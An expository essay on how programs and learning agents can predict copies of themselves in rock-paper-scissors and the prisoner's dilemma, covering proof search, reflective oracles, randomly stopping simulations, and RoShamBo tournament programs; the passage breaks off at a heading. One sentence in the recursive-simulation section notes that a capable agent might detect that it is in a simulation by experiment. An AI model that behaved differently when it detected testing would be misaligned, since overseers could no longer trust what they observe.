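Scriven took the contradiction to show that the avoider's choice is unpredictable, while Lewis and Richardson took it to show that his predictor and avoider can't both exist. Their reading suits copies better because each copy is both predictor and avoider, so neither player can have more time than the other. More time wouldn't always help, though. The program that compares texts has plenty of time to predict its copy's rock, but it can't defy that prediction without making it false.

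### Searching for a proof instead

An agent might prove what its copy will do without running the copy, just as a programmer can prove that a sorting program works without running it on every possible list. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma this way. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

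Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they might seem equally free to defect. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this about FairBot, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. A FairBot that searches only proofs up to some length also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough, so it finishes, unlike a program that simulates its copy.

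A rock-paper-scissors player could search for a proof that its opponent will play a particular move, then play the move that beats it, or play rock if it finds no proof. Suppose it checks every proof up to a million characters long. If one of them proved that its copy will play rock, both the player and the copy would find it and play paper, so the proof's conclusion would be false. The same goes for paper and scissors. If the axioms prove only truths, the search therefore finds no such proof, and both copies play rock.

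These players can't use Löb's theorem, because it requires a statement that would be true if it were provable, and a proof that the copy will show rock would make the copy show paper.

One can still prove that the copies show rock by writing out the whole failed search step by step, but that proof has to be longer than a million characters. An opponent with a higher limit could find it and win with paper. If both copies raise their limits, the shortest proof gets longer too, so neither can find it. Lewis and Richardson's avoider and predictor have the same problem, with amounts of calculation in place of proof lengths.

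Barasz and colleagues mention another approach, looking for pairs of moves that are consistent with both players' rules. They object that there are often several such pairs, or none. Two FairBots have two such pairs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while two players who each show whatever beats the other's move have none. Barasz and colleagues leave open what would happen if players reasoned with probabilities instead of proofs, which would allow mixed strategies. They also point out that no program can do best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

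Proof search can also finish with a bad answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and looks for proofs of what it would get in each case. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a false assumption implies anything, and the agent doesn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. A rock-paper-scissors player that compared its moves this way could reject paper because it proved that paper loses, even though the proof works only because the player doesn't play paper.

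### Learning from past rounds

Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that in some games, players who can't read each other's source code can't learn to predict each other, even by playing many times.

Foster and Young start with two people, A and B, who play matching pennies once a day. A wants the coins to match, and B wants them to differ. If the prize is always a dollar, each can toss a fair coin and correctly predict that the other will too. They then change the prizes. A wins an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails, while B wins a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins differ. Neither knows how much the other likes these things. For ten days, B has alternated between tails and heads, and tails is due next. A expects tails and so plans to show tails. If B is good at predicting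 A, she foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong.

Both players can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomize. But a rational player randomizes only if both moves are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B's tastes in cones, chips, coke and milkshakes would have to make her two moves equally valuable at exactly that probability. Ten days of play could have led her to only finitely many predictions, and her tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability of an exact balance is zero.

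This version of the argument, which goes back to the economist James Jordan, assumes that players care only about the current round. The theorem also covers players who plan ahead.

- Two players repeat a finite zero-sum game forever, and every equilibrium of that game gives every move some chance.
- Before the first round, small independent random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, alter the payoffs. Each player knows only its own.
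- Both players are perfectly rational, and give later rounds at least slightly less weight than earlier ones.
- They base their predictions only on the moves they have seen, using any learning rule and any starting beliefs.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also doesn't come close to an equilibrium. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if the average squared gap between its forecasts and the other's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, so occasional mistakes don't matter. They show that if both players did learn, both would randomize in every round for long stretches, which again requires an exact balance that has probability zero.

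An earlier result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer seems to conflict with this. They showed that players learn to predict each other if their starting beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies actually in use. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player believes the other is tossing a coin with some fixed bias. Given almost any estimate of the bias, one move looks better, so every day each player makes a definite choice rather than tossing a coin as the other believes.

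Rock-paper-scissors meets the first condition, because its only equilibrium gives each move a chance of one third. Exact copies don't meet the second, because they have the same payoffs and know it. The theorem applies to two players who have the same learning rule but slightly different private tastes. Harsanyi used such tastes to explain how players with definite reasons for their moves can appear to choose at random. For Foster and Young's players, these tastes make forecasting difficult, because giving each move a chance of one third is a bad forecast about someone who has already settled on rock.

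Under the theorem, an outside observer could still see regularities, such as overall frequencies that approach the equilibrium mix. The two versions of the paper leave it unclear how often the players predict wrongly. According to the working paper's abstract, someone makes a bad prediction in almost every period, while the abstract published in 2001 claims this only for "a positive fraction of the time". The published wording seems safer, since the theorem rules out only an average error that shrinks to zero.

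### An exception for copies

Copies can still choose a move despite these proofs. For example, a program can compare its opponent's text with its own and play rock if they are identical. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and plays the move that beats the result. This program wins against any other deterministic opponent whose run finishes. Against its copy, it correctly predicts rock but plays rock too, when the best response is paper. Copies that choose among the three moves with equal probability, using independent random bits, do play best responses, but they can't predict each other's moves. No program lets both copies predict each other's moves and also play best responses.

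The exception for identical texts also fails if someone renames a single variable in one of the copies. The texts no longer match, so each program runs the other and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues criticize CliqueBot on similar grounds, since two versions that encode programs differently would defect against each other even though they follow the same rule.

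## Formal constructions: how a program can reason about its copy and still stop

The diagonal argument rules out definite predictions when both players respond to their predictions. A player could still predict the probabilities of its copy's moves, but it can't find them by running the copy, because neither run would finish. Researchers have got round this either by giving the program an idealised device to consult instead of running the copy, or by keeping the simulation but making it stop at random.

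### An oracle that is allowed to guess

Fallenstein and colleagues designed such a device, the reflective oracle, for programs that can toss coins. A program can ask it only whether machine *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. *M* may consult the same oracle, so some questions are partly about the oracle's own answers. Two conditions define the oracle.

- If *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle always answers yes.
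- If *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle always answers no.

If the probability is exactly *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any odds. It randomizes each answer independently, so two programs that make the same query can get different answers.

A machine built to contradict the oracle shows why the guessing matters. It queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If it returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer yes, and the machine would never return 1. If it returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always answer no, and the machine would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, where the oracle may guess. If the oracle says yes half the time, the machine returns 1 half the time.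 If the query were about a probability of 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to say yes 20 per cent of the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by a fixed-point argument much like Nash's. One list gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each possible question, and another gives the probability that each machine returns 1. A rule revises each list to fit the other, and a theorem related to Brouwer's guarantees that some pair of lists already fits together. They also show that, for some finite sets of questions, the oracle's answers can be obtained from the Nash equilibria of a game constructed for the purpose.

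### An agent made of one question

An agent can use this oracle to choose between two options, 0 and 1. Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the options have expected payoffs *u*₀ and *u*₁. The agent describes a machine *E* that returns 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1) / 2

The probability of *E* is more than one half if option 1 is better and less than one half if option 0 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half and takes option 1 if the answer is yes, so it always takes the better option. If the two options are equally good, the oracle may give either answer.

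To compute the payoffs, *E* has to run a model of the world that includes the other player, which would normally start an endless simulation. But the other player only queries the oracle, and a program can query the oracle about a machine without running that machine, so every run finishes.

In the mismatching game, two copies of the same program each score 1 if one says heads and the other says tails, and 0 otherwise. Let *x* be the probability that a given copy says heads. Saying heads then has an expected score of 1 − *x*, and saying tails has an expected score of *x*, so with heads as option 1, *E* returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. But *x* is also the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked about *E*. So *E* behaves like the machine built to contradict the oracle, and *x* must be one half.

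Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. The result also bears on the indifference objection, that players in equilibrium have no incentive to use the exact probabilities it requires. Each agent queries the oracle about which option is better and acts on the answer, so the randomness comes from the oracle and not from any intention to mix.

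The agents follow causal decision theory, because each compares its options while holding the other player's program fixed. Two of them would therefore defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein and colleagues note that their conditions resemble the test of ratifiability.

### Three moves

With more than two options, the agent compares them in pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, it can first check whether paper has a higher expected score than rock, and then whether scissors has a higher expected score than the option it kept.

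If both copies play each move with probability 1/3, every move has an expected payoff of 0, so the oracle may choose between moves at random, but only with certain odds. Suppose it picks paper over rock half the time, and scissors over the winner of that comparison half the time. The agent then plays scissors with probability 1/2, and rock and paper with probability 1/4 each. Against a copy that does the same, the expected payoff is +1/4 for rock, 0 for scissors and −1/4 for paper. Rock is strictly better, so the oracle would have to pick it every time, which contradicts the assumed odds.

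If the oracle instead picks scissors over the survivor only one third of the time, each move has probability 1/3 and an expected payoff of 0, so the oracle's answers are consistent. Other odds also work. For example, the oracle could pick paper over rock one third of the time, pick scissors over rock half the time, and never pick scissors over paper. The copies would still play each move one third of the time, because the game has no other equilibrium.

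Fallenstein and colleagues defined their oracle for machines that return 0 or 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to any finite number of symbols, so a machine can return rock, paper or scissors directly. The oracle assigns a probability to each symbol, and the probabilities add up to 1.

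An agent can find these probabilities without running its copy, by repeatedly halving the range. It asks whether its copy's chance of playing rock is above 1/2 (no), above 1/4 (yes), above 3/8 (no) and above 5/16 (yes). After ten questions, the range is less than a thousandth wide.

However, the agent can't rely on more questions of this kind to choose a move. It might find that two moves have the same value to a hundred decimal places and still not know whether they differ at the next. Wyeth and colleagues therefore have the agent ask the oracle directly which move is better, and accept a random answer if the two are exactly equal, as they are at equilibrium in this game.

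### What the oracle leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play. In the matching game, where two copies score by saying the same word, both can always say heads, both can always say tails, or each can say heads with probability one half. Each of these equilibria is consistent with some reflective oracle. If the agents have an oracle that leads them to randomize, they match only half the time, and their program can't select a better one.

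The construction also requires the oracle to answer each agent independently. Exact copies would get the same answers, so they would always show the same move. The oracle therefore solves the problem for copies that share only a program, but exact copies still have to rely on the symmetry argument.

No one can build a reflective oracle, because no program can compute all its answers. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. That is, a program can produce a series of estimates that get as close to the oracle's true odds as anyone likes, though nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

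The program puts all the questions in order. At stage *k* it considers only the first *k*, rounds the probability of a yes to each one to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the machines for at most *k* steps to check that the probabilities are consistent so far. It then extends its answers to the next question. If no extension is consistent, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so its answers converge. An agent relying on these estimates would keep revising its beliefs about its copy, as an agent in the loop does, but the revisions would shrink towards zero.

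Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They suggest it might make more sense for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. The assumption seems easiest to justify for copies, which already share everything else about how they decide.

### Learning to predict a player as capable as oneself

So far the agents have known each other's programs. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, mentioned in the previous section, is about players who don't, and who learn about each other from repeated play. It requires each player's starting beliefs to give some probability to the strategies actually in use, a condition known as having a grain of truth. This is hard to satisfy because a player's response to its beliefs about the others may be a strategy that nobody's beliefs allowed for.

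Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player believes that its opponent will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The player's best response is a strategy of the same kind, so two such players can be right about each other. But if they also consider that the opponent might play tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may be a strategy that neither player has considered. Adding it to the strategies they consider can change the best response again.

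The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that avoids this regress. A player unsure which strategy in the set its opponent is using must have a best response that is also in the set. The set of all ordinary programs doesn't meet this requirement, because predicting all of them takes something more powerful than any of them.

Leike and colleagues use the set of all strategies that programs with a reflective oracle can carry out. Some of these programs sometimes run forever, so the probabilities of their moves add up to less than one, and the oracle assigns the missing probability to some move. A player can then average the predictions of every program in the set, giving each some weight. Both the averaging program and a best response to it belong to the set. The averaging program has to consult the oracle about itself, but it never runs itself.

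Wyeth and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict Foster and Young's impossibility proof, which relies on two moves almost never being exactly equal in value. Foster and Young drew the players' payoffs from a continuous range, but with reflective oracles the payoffs must be computable by a program, which rules out almost all the numbers in such a range. The oracle's choices about programs that never finish also affect the players' predictions, which lets it make two moves exactly equal in value.

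A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the players don't know the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies. The first player, who wants the coins to match, repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always shows heads. The first therefore wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. The second could do better by showing tails more often, but it believes that any departure from its routine would probably mean never scoring again. The first believes the same about its own routine. Neither ever departs from its routine, so neither learns that its belief is wrong.

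The remedy is to make the players experiment, using a method called Thompson sampling. A player picks a hypothesis about its situation at random, favoring likelier ones, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that players who do this come arbitrarily close to playing best responses to each other, even if they start out unaware that they have an opponent.

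The earlier paper had claimed without proof that players who know the game and play best responses to their beliefs would also converge. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, corrected this part and proved convergence for games that players repeat forever. In matching pennies, if both players care almost only about the current round, they end up showing each side about half the time. This is surprising because a player responding to its beliefs never needs to randomize.

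Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for such a player to start at an equilibrium, though. If its opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually played rock, it might play paper. Two copies of the same program with these beliefs could begin by responding to each other's habits and still approach an even mix of the three moves.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The players in these proofs treat the opponent's strategy as independent of their own. A player could face its copy for a thousand rounds and learn the copy's move probabilities without ever reasoning "it will probably do what I do". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can reason this way.

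Meulemans and colleagues start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and gives simpler ones more weight, but it treats itself as outside the environment. The agents they study instead consider whole universes, each containing the agent along with everything else. Such an agent has to predict its own actions as well as its observations, so it is uncertain about itself in the same way that it is uncertain about others.

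So an agent's action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The strength of that evidence depends on how much shorter a joint description of the two agents is than two separate ones. A universe with two copies of a program takes hardly more text to describe than a universe with one, since the second copy needs only an instruction to repeat the first. An agent that favours simple universes will therefore give some weight to the possibility that others are like it. Demski and Garrabrant had asked how an agent's control over another's choice should weaken as the two become less alike, and the saving in description length is one way to measure that likeness.

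These agents follow evidential decision theory, so two copies can cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the reflective-oracle agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect. Meulemans and colleagues define a new equilibrium for such agents, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to everyone else's. They prove that their agents approach such equilibria if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. To guarantee this grain of truth, they construct an alternative to the reflective oracle: a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

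An agent like this that had learned it was facing an exact copy would accept the symmetry argument and stop there. If the copy runs the same program but draws its moves separately, the agent's own move becomes weaker evidence about the copy's move as the agent learns how likely the program is to play each move. Once it knows those probabilities, its own move provides no further evidence.

### Simulation that stops at random

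A program can avoid both the oracle and the endless regress by giving each simulation a small chance of ending the chain. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed such a program for the prisoner's dilemma. With some small probability, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move.

When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of the simulated programs randomly cooperates without simulating anything. Each program in the chain then copies the move of the one it simulated, so both real players cooperate. If the chance of stopping is 10 per cent, the program cooperates only 10 per cent of the time against an opponent that always defects. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with each level of simulation acting as an earlier round.

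Oesterheld's program also cooperates with differently written versions of itself, because it responds to what its opponent does. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text, so it defects against a version in which a single variable has been renamed.

The same idea applies to rock-paper-scissors, though this program and its figures are not Oesterheld's. With probability 0.1 the program plays rock. Otherwise it simulates its copy, using fresh random bits, and plays the move that beats the simulated copy's move.

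Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities that the program plays rock, paper and scissors. It plays rock either because it stopped at once or because the simulated copy played scissors, so *r* = 0.1 + 0.9*s*. It plays paper only if the simulated copy played rock, and scissors only if the copy played paper, so *p* = 0.9*r* and *s* = 0.9*p*. Substituting gives *r* = 0.1 + 0.729*r*, so *r* = 0.1/0.271, or about 0.369. Paper has probability 0.332 and scissors 0.299. The program runs nine nested simulations on average.

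An opponent that knows these probabilities can play paper every time. It wins against rock 36.9% of the time and loses to scissors 29.9% of the time, for an average gain of 0.07 a round. Lowering the chance of stopping makes the program harder to exploit but slower.

| Chance of stopping | Nested simulations, on average | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Opponent's gain from always playing paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
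| 0.5 | 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.369 | 0.332 | 0.299 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.3337 | 0.3333 | 0.3330 | 0.0007 |

As the chance of stopping falls towards zero, all three probabilities approach one third. This is because the program's move depends only on the remainder when the number of simulations is divided by three, and when the chain is long, the three remainders are almost equally likely. The program still follows the original loop, one step per level of simulation, but it gets close to the equilibrium because nothing, including the program itself, can predict where the loop will stop.

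The simulated copy and the real one draw separate bits, so their moves agree only about 34 per cent of the time, barely better than a guess. The program would be harder to exploit if it estimated its copy's probabilities from many simulations and played the best response, but then it might never finish. If each run that doesn't stop starts two simulations instead of one, the number of runs tends to grow faster than the random stops end them. With a stopping chance of 0.1, the whole process finishes only one time in nine. It is certain to finish only if the stopping chance is at least one half.

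Each simulation needs fresh random bits. Suppose it reused the bits of the run that started it. If the agent's bits led it to simulate its copy, the copy would have the same bits and also start a simulation, as would every copy after it. Nine times in ten the program would never finish, and one time in ten both players would show rock.

Using fresh bits for each simulation still doesn't let an agent beat its exact copy. If the real agent and the real copy draw the same bits, they run chains of the same length and tie, like the copies in the previous section that simulated to a fixed depth.

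In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study how much programs like Oesterheld's can achieve. They prove that these programs finish with probability 1 when they play each other. Their own simulation-based programs can sustain many more outcomes than Oesterheld's original design, especially if the players share a source of randomness. Without one, simulation-based programs can't reach every outcome that programs that compare texts can.

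### Watching the same simulation

In Oesterheld's design, each player runs its own simulation, but in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), both players watch the same one. Before they move, a device simulates the two of them playing the game. The simulated players also have a device, which shows them another simulation, and so on. At each level, the device has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of failing to run, in which case the players at that level must move without seeing a simulation. Players at every higher level see all the moves made at the levels below them.

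The players can't tell whether they are real, but they care only about the result of the real game. A player that sees forty levels below it doesn't know how many are above it. Kovarik and colleagues show that it should put the chance that it is real at 1 per cent, however many levels it sees.

"Recursive Joint Simulation in Games" considers players who watch a simulation of their game before they act. The simulated players first watch a simulation of their own, and so on, with a small chance at each level that the simulation fails and the regress stops. The paper proves that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with each round counting slightly less than the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Players can therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each doing so unless it has seen the other defect in a deeper simulation. Defecting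 would benefit a player only if it were real, and it is far more likely to be in a simulation that the real players are watching.

The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, therefore applies. Each player has a best average score that they can guarantee however the others play. If the device rarely refuses, the players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives everyone more than their guaranteed score. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors that score is 0, and one player can average more than 0 only if the other averages less, so the device gives the players nothing new to agree on.

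Simulation does help if a tie scores −1 for each player. Mixing evenly then guarantees a player an average of −1/3, so the players can gain by taking turns winning. Kovarik and colleagues don't discuss this game, but their theorem covers it. Suppose same-program copies can tell which of them is player 1. They could agree that player 1 wins if they see an even number of simulations and player 2 wins if they see an odd number, and that both will mix evenly if either has ever broken the agreement. If both keep to it, each averages about 0.

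A player whose turn it is to lose could switch moves and win, raising its score by 2 points, but only in the 1 per cent of cases where it is real. In the other 99 per cent, the players above it would see the switch and start mixing evenly, which would lower its score by about 1/3 of a point. The player therefore does better by keeping the agreement. Without the device, the player due to lose would always gain by switching, and the loop would begin again.

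All this depends on the players being unable to recognise a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent might recognise one, for example by running an experiment that the simulation gets wrong. The folk theorem also allows bad outcomes, since one player could use the threat of punishment to demand an unfair share.

### Statements about their own probability

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) instead describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted, and revises them at each step. An ordinary computer could run it, though far too slowly to be practical.

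"Logical Induction" treats the probability of a statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Its algorithm sets prices so that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the probabilities were wrong in a regular way, a trader could exploit the pattern.

Garrabrant and co-authors apply this to a series of statements about the algorithm itself, one for each day. Each day's statement is that the algorithm will give that very statement a probability below, say, 0.8 on that day. If the algorithm gives it a probability of 0.7, the statement is true and the ticket was too cheap. If it gives 0.9, the statement is false and the ticket was worthless. A trader who noticed prices staying well below 0.8 could keep buying, and one who noticed them staying well above 0.8 could keep selling. Either would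 make unlimited profits, which the algorithm doesn't allow, so its probabilities for these statements must approach 0.8 as the days pass.

The same holds for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of one half, the statement resembles the machine built to contradict its oracle. The oracle's answers give that machine a probability of exactly one half from the start, while a logical inductor only approaches one half as it learns how such statements work.

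## Computer experiments: programs and learners that play opponents like themselves

Programmers have also written ordinary programs that play many rounds, look for patterns in the opponent's moves and try to avoid patterns in their own. Such a program can use the record of past rounds to check its guesses about how deeply its opponent reasons, so it doesn't have to work this out from first principles.

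### Six ways to use one forecast

Darse Billings organized two international tournaments for these programs, in 1999 and 2000, under the game's other name, RoShamBo. A match lasted 1,000 rounds, and both programs could see all previous moves. In his announcement, *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (1999), Billings barred programs that simply choose at random and added that nobody should want to enter one. A random player can't lose on average, but it can't exploit weak opponents either, so it finishes in the middle of the standings. Billings called random play "optimal" and distinguished it from "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses but risks being exploited.

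Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first tournament, and Egnor (2000) described it in the *ICGA Journal*. The program's name comes from *The Princess Bride*, in which a man tries to deduce which of two cups his opponent has poisoned.

Iocaine Powder starts with a predictor, a rule that forecasts a player's next move from past moves. For example, a predictor might find the previous time the last few moves occurred in the same order and forecast whatever came next. The program applies the predictor to its opponent's moves. It also applies the predictor to its own moves, to find out what an opponent with the same predictor would forecast.

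Suppose the predictor forecasts rock from the opponent and paper from the program itself. The program then has these options.

| Option | What the program assumes | Its reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The opponent follows its pattern and shows rock | paper |
| 2 | The opponent expects the program to follow its own pattern (paper), so it shows scissors | rock |
| 3 | The opponent expects option 1 (paper), so it shows scissors | rock |
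| 4 | The opponent expects option 2 (rock), so it shows paper | scissors |
| 5 | The opponent expects option 3 (rock), so it shows paper | scissors |
| 6 | The opponent expects option 4 (scissors), so it shows rock | paper |

A seventh option, which assumes that the opponent expects option 5, would always give the same reply as option 1. Replies repeat every three steps and there are two starting forecasts, so second-guessing produces only six different rules, however long it continues.

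To choose among them, the program calculates how each would have scored in earlier rounds and follows the one with the best record. It can score even options it has never used, because each round reveals the opponent's move. If the program has several predictors, it has six options for each.

### How the programs did

Iocaine Powder won all 25 runs of the open competition and finished first in all six sets of 25 runs among the strongest entries, according to a contest report quoted by Boing Boing (2002). In the report's view, it would also have been a worthy winner of the second tournament, after rivals had learned from the first. ICGA's *Roshambo* records that it came third in that tournament, behind Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg and Doug Meserve's Meminator.

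Some strong entries hardly used randomness. Jason Hutchens's MegaHAL, which came third in 1999, was built on a data-compression algorithm. In the discussion under Billings's announcement, Hutchens said that MegaHAL drew fewer than five random numbers per 100 moves against the sample opponents, and that it still easily beat the next-best algorithm if he replaced each random choice with rock.

A later online contest, RPSContest, shows a similar gap between predicting and randomizing. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, random play wins about 50 per cent of matches and the top programs win 80 to 90 per cent. These figures depend on which programs enter, since no program can expect to beat a random one more than half the time. According to *Iocaine Powder* (2019), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, variations on Egnor's idea are still the core of the best programs.

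In the 1999 discussion, Lee Daniel Crocker described an entry that plays predictably for several rounds, waits for the opponent to start exploiting the pattern, and then plays whatever beats the exploiting move. Hutchens suspected that against a good opponent this would always lose more points during the predictable rounds than it won back afterwards. David desJardins answered that any opponent that isn't random must have some weakness that lets the entry win back more than it lost. He is right that a suitable strategy exists, but a program still has to find it within 1,000 rounds, against an opponent that may be changing its own strategy.

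### When such a program meets its copy

Under the tournament's rules, some programs playing against themselves would have been exact copies and others same-program copies. Billings let entrants supply their own random number generators but required a fixed seed, which starts the generator from the same point every time, so that he could reproduce the results. Two runs of such a program, played against each other, would draw the same numbers, while copies that took turns drawing from the tournament's own generator would get different ones.

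Exact copies of Iocaine Powder would tie in every round. Their records would be identical, so the predictor would forecast the same move for both. Options 1 and 4 would therefore always give the same reply, as would options 2 and 5, and options 3 and 6.

The regress would then return in the choice between options. Whichever option the two copies used, the next option on the list would have won the round, so its record would improve until both copies switched to it. Then the record of the option after that would start to improve. A simplified version has one predictor, counts all past rounds equally and switches only when another option has a strictly higher total. Against its exact copy, it uses its starting option for one round, the next for 3, the next for 6, and then 9, 12 and so on. If each round instead counts 10 per cent less than the one after it, the program never uses the same option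 for more than 11 rounds in a row.

A standard precaution in the MetaFilter discussion is to switch to random play after detecting that one is losing. Exact copies playing each other would never trigger it, because the score stays level.

That precaution can also fail against an opponent that isn't a copy. Billings announced that Tim Dierks had won an unofficial class for programs that broke the spirit of the rules. Dierks's program, Nostradamus, worked out the internal state of the tournament's random number generator and beat the random player in every round. The random player still chose evenly among rock, paper and scissors, but Nostradamus had access to the same random numbers, as an exact copy would.

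Two copies of the same program can stop tying once their moves differ in a single round. Perry Friedman, who put several of these programs online, described one that was deterministic after a random first move. If two copies of it draw their first moves separately, the moves match with probability 1/3, and the copies then have identical records and tie forever. With probability 2/3, one copy wins the first round. Their records differ from then on, so the deterministic rule can give them different moves. One copy may then win the match by a wide margin, but the two are equally likely to win.

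### How much depth pays

The six options are also six depths of reasoning, since each assumes an opponent that reasons one step further than the last. A player that always used the same depth could still lose by reasoning too many steps ahead.

A player that can return to shallower reasoning avoids this problem, but extra depth may still help it little. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij tested this in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), which simulates repeated competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors. The simulated players differ in how many layers of "she thinks that I think" they can handle. Each player makes a forecast at every depth it can use and relies more on the depths whose forecasts have been right.

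In these simulations, players that modelled the opponent's view of them clearly beat players that only tracked moves. Players that reasoned one layer deeper clearly beat the modelling players, but a third layer gave only a limited advantage.

Phasenbott's programmer, whose program finished second in the 1999 tournament, reached a similar conclusion after testing Iocaine Powder's second-guessing. According to a source code comment quoted in the MetaFilter discussion, this wasn't worthwhile after the first couple of steps. If none of the basic predictors fitted the opponent, the program's choices became "so subtle as to be effectively random".

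These results concern opponents whose play has detectable patterns and whose depth differs from the player's. If both players can use the same depths, each can learn which depth the other is using and move one step beyond it, as the copies of Iocaine Powder do.

### Counting the opponent's moves

The simplest learners don't try to anticipate their opponent's reasoning. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace work on modelling opponents back to fictitious play, a method George Brown published in 1951. A player using it assumes that the opponent picks moves with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from how often the opponent has made each move, and plays the best response.

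Suppose two copies start with rock and change moves only when another move looks strictly better. After one round, each has seen rock once, so both switch to paper. They play paper for three rounds, until scissors looks better, and then play scissors for six. These stretches of a single move are the same lengths as the simplified Iocaine Powder's stretches of a single option. The table shows how often each copy has made each move by the end of each stretch.

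| Stretch | Move | Rounds in stretch | Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | paper | 3 | 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 3 | scissors | 6 | 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 6 | scissors | 15 | 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% |
| 30 | scissors | 87 | 1,306 | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| 300 | scissors | 897 | 134,551 | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.6% |

The overall frequencies approach one third each, as Julia Robinson's 1951 theorem guarantees for two-player zero-sum games. But neither copy ever randomizes. By the 300th stretch, each shows the same move almost 900 times in a row, and anyone who noticed the pattern could beat either of them in nearly every round. The copies don't detect it because each only counts the other's moves and ignores their order.

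A learner can do much better by drawing one of the opponent's past moves at random and playing the move that beats it. Suppose two copies of this learner, drawing independently, have each played rock 60 times, paper 30 times and scissors 10 times. Each next plays paper with probability 0.6, scissors with 0.3 and rock with 0.1. After another 100 rounds, their overall shares average 39 per cent rock, 38 per cent paper and 23 per cent scissors. By 1,000 rounds, the average shares are within one percentage point of a third each. Unlike the copies in the table, these learners also come close to playing each move with probability one third in any single round.

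Learners that predict an opponent's next move from past sequences can also seem random without choosing moves at random. West and Lebiere, in *Simple games as dynamic, coupled systems* (2001), modelled players as simple networks that learn which move tends to follow the opponent's last one or two. When two networks play, each adjusts to the other, which breaks up the pattern the other has just learned and makes their play look irregular. A network that tracked the opponent's last two moves had an advantage over one that tracked only the last.

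### When learning circles and when it settles

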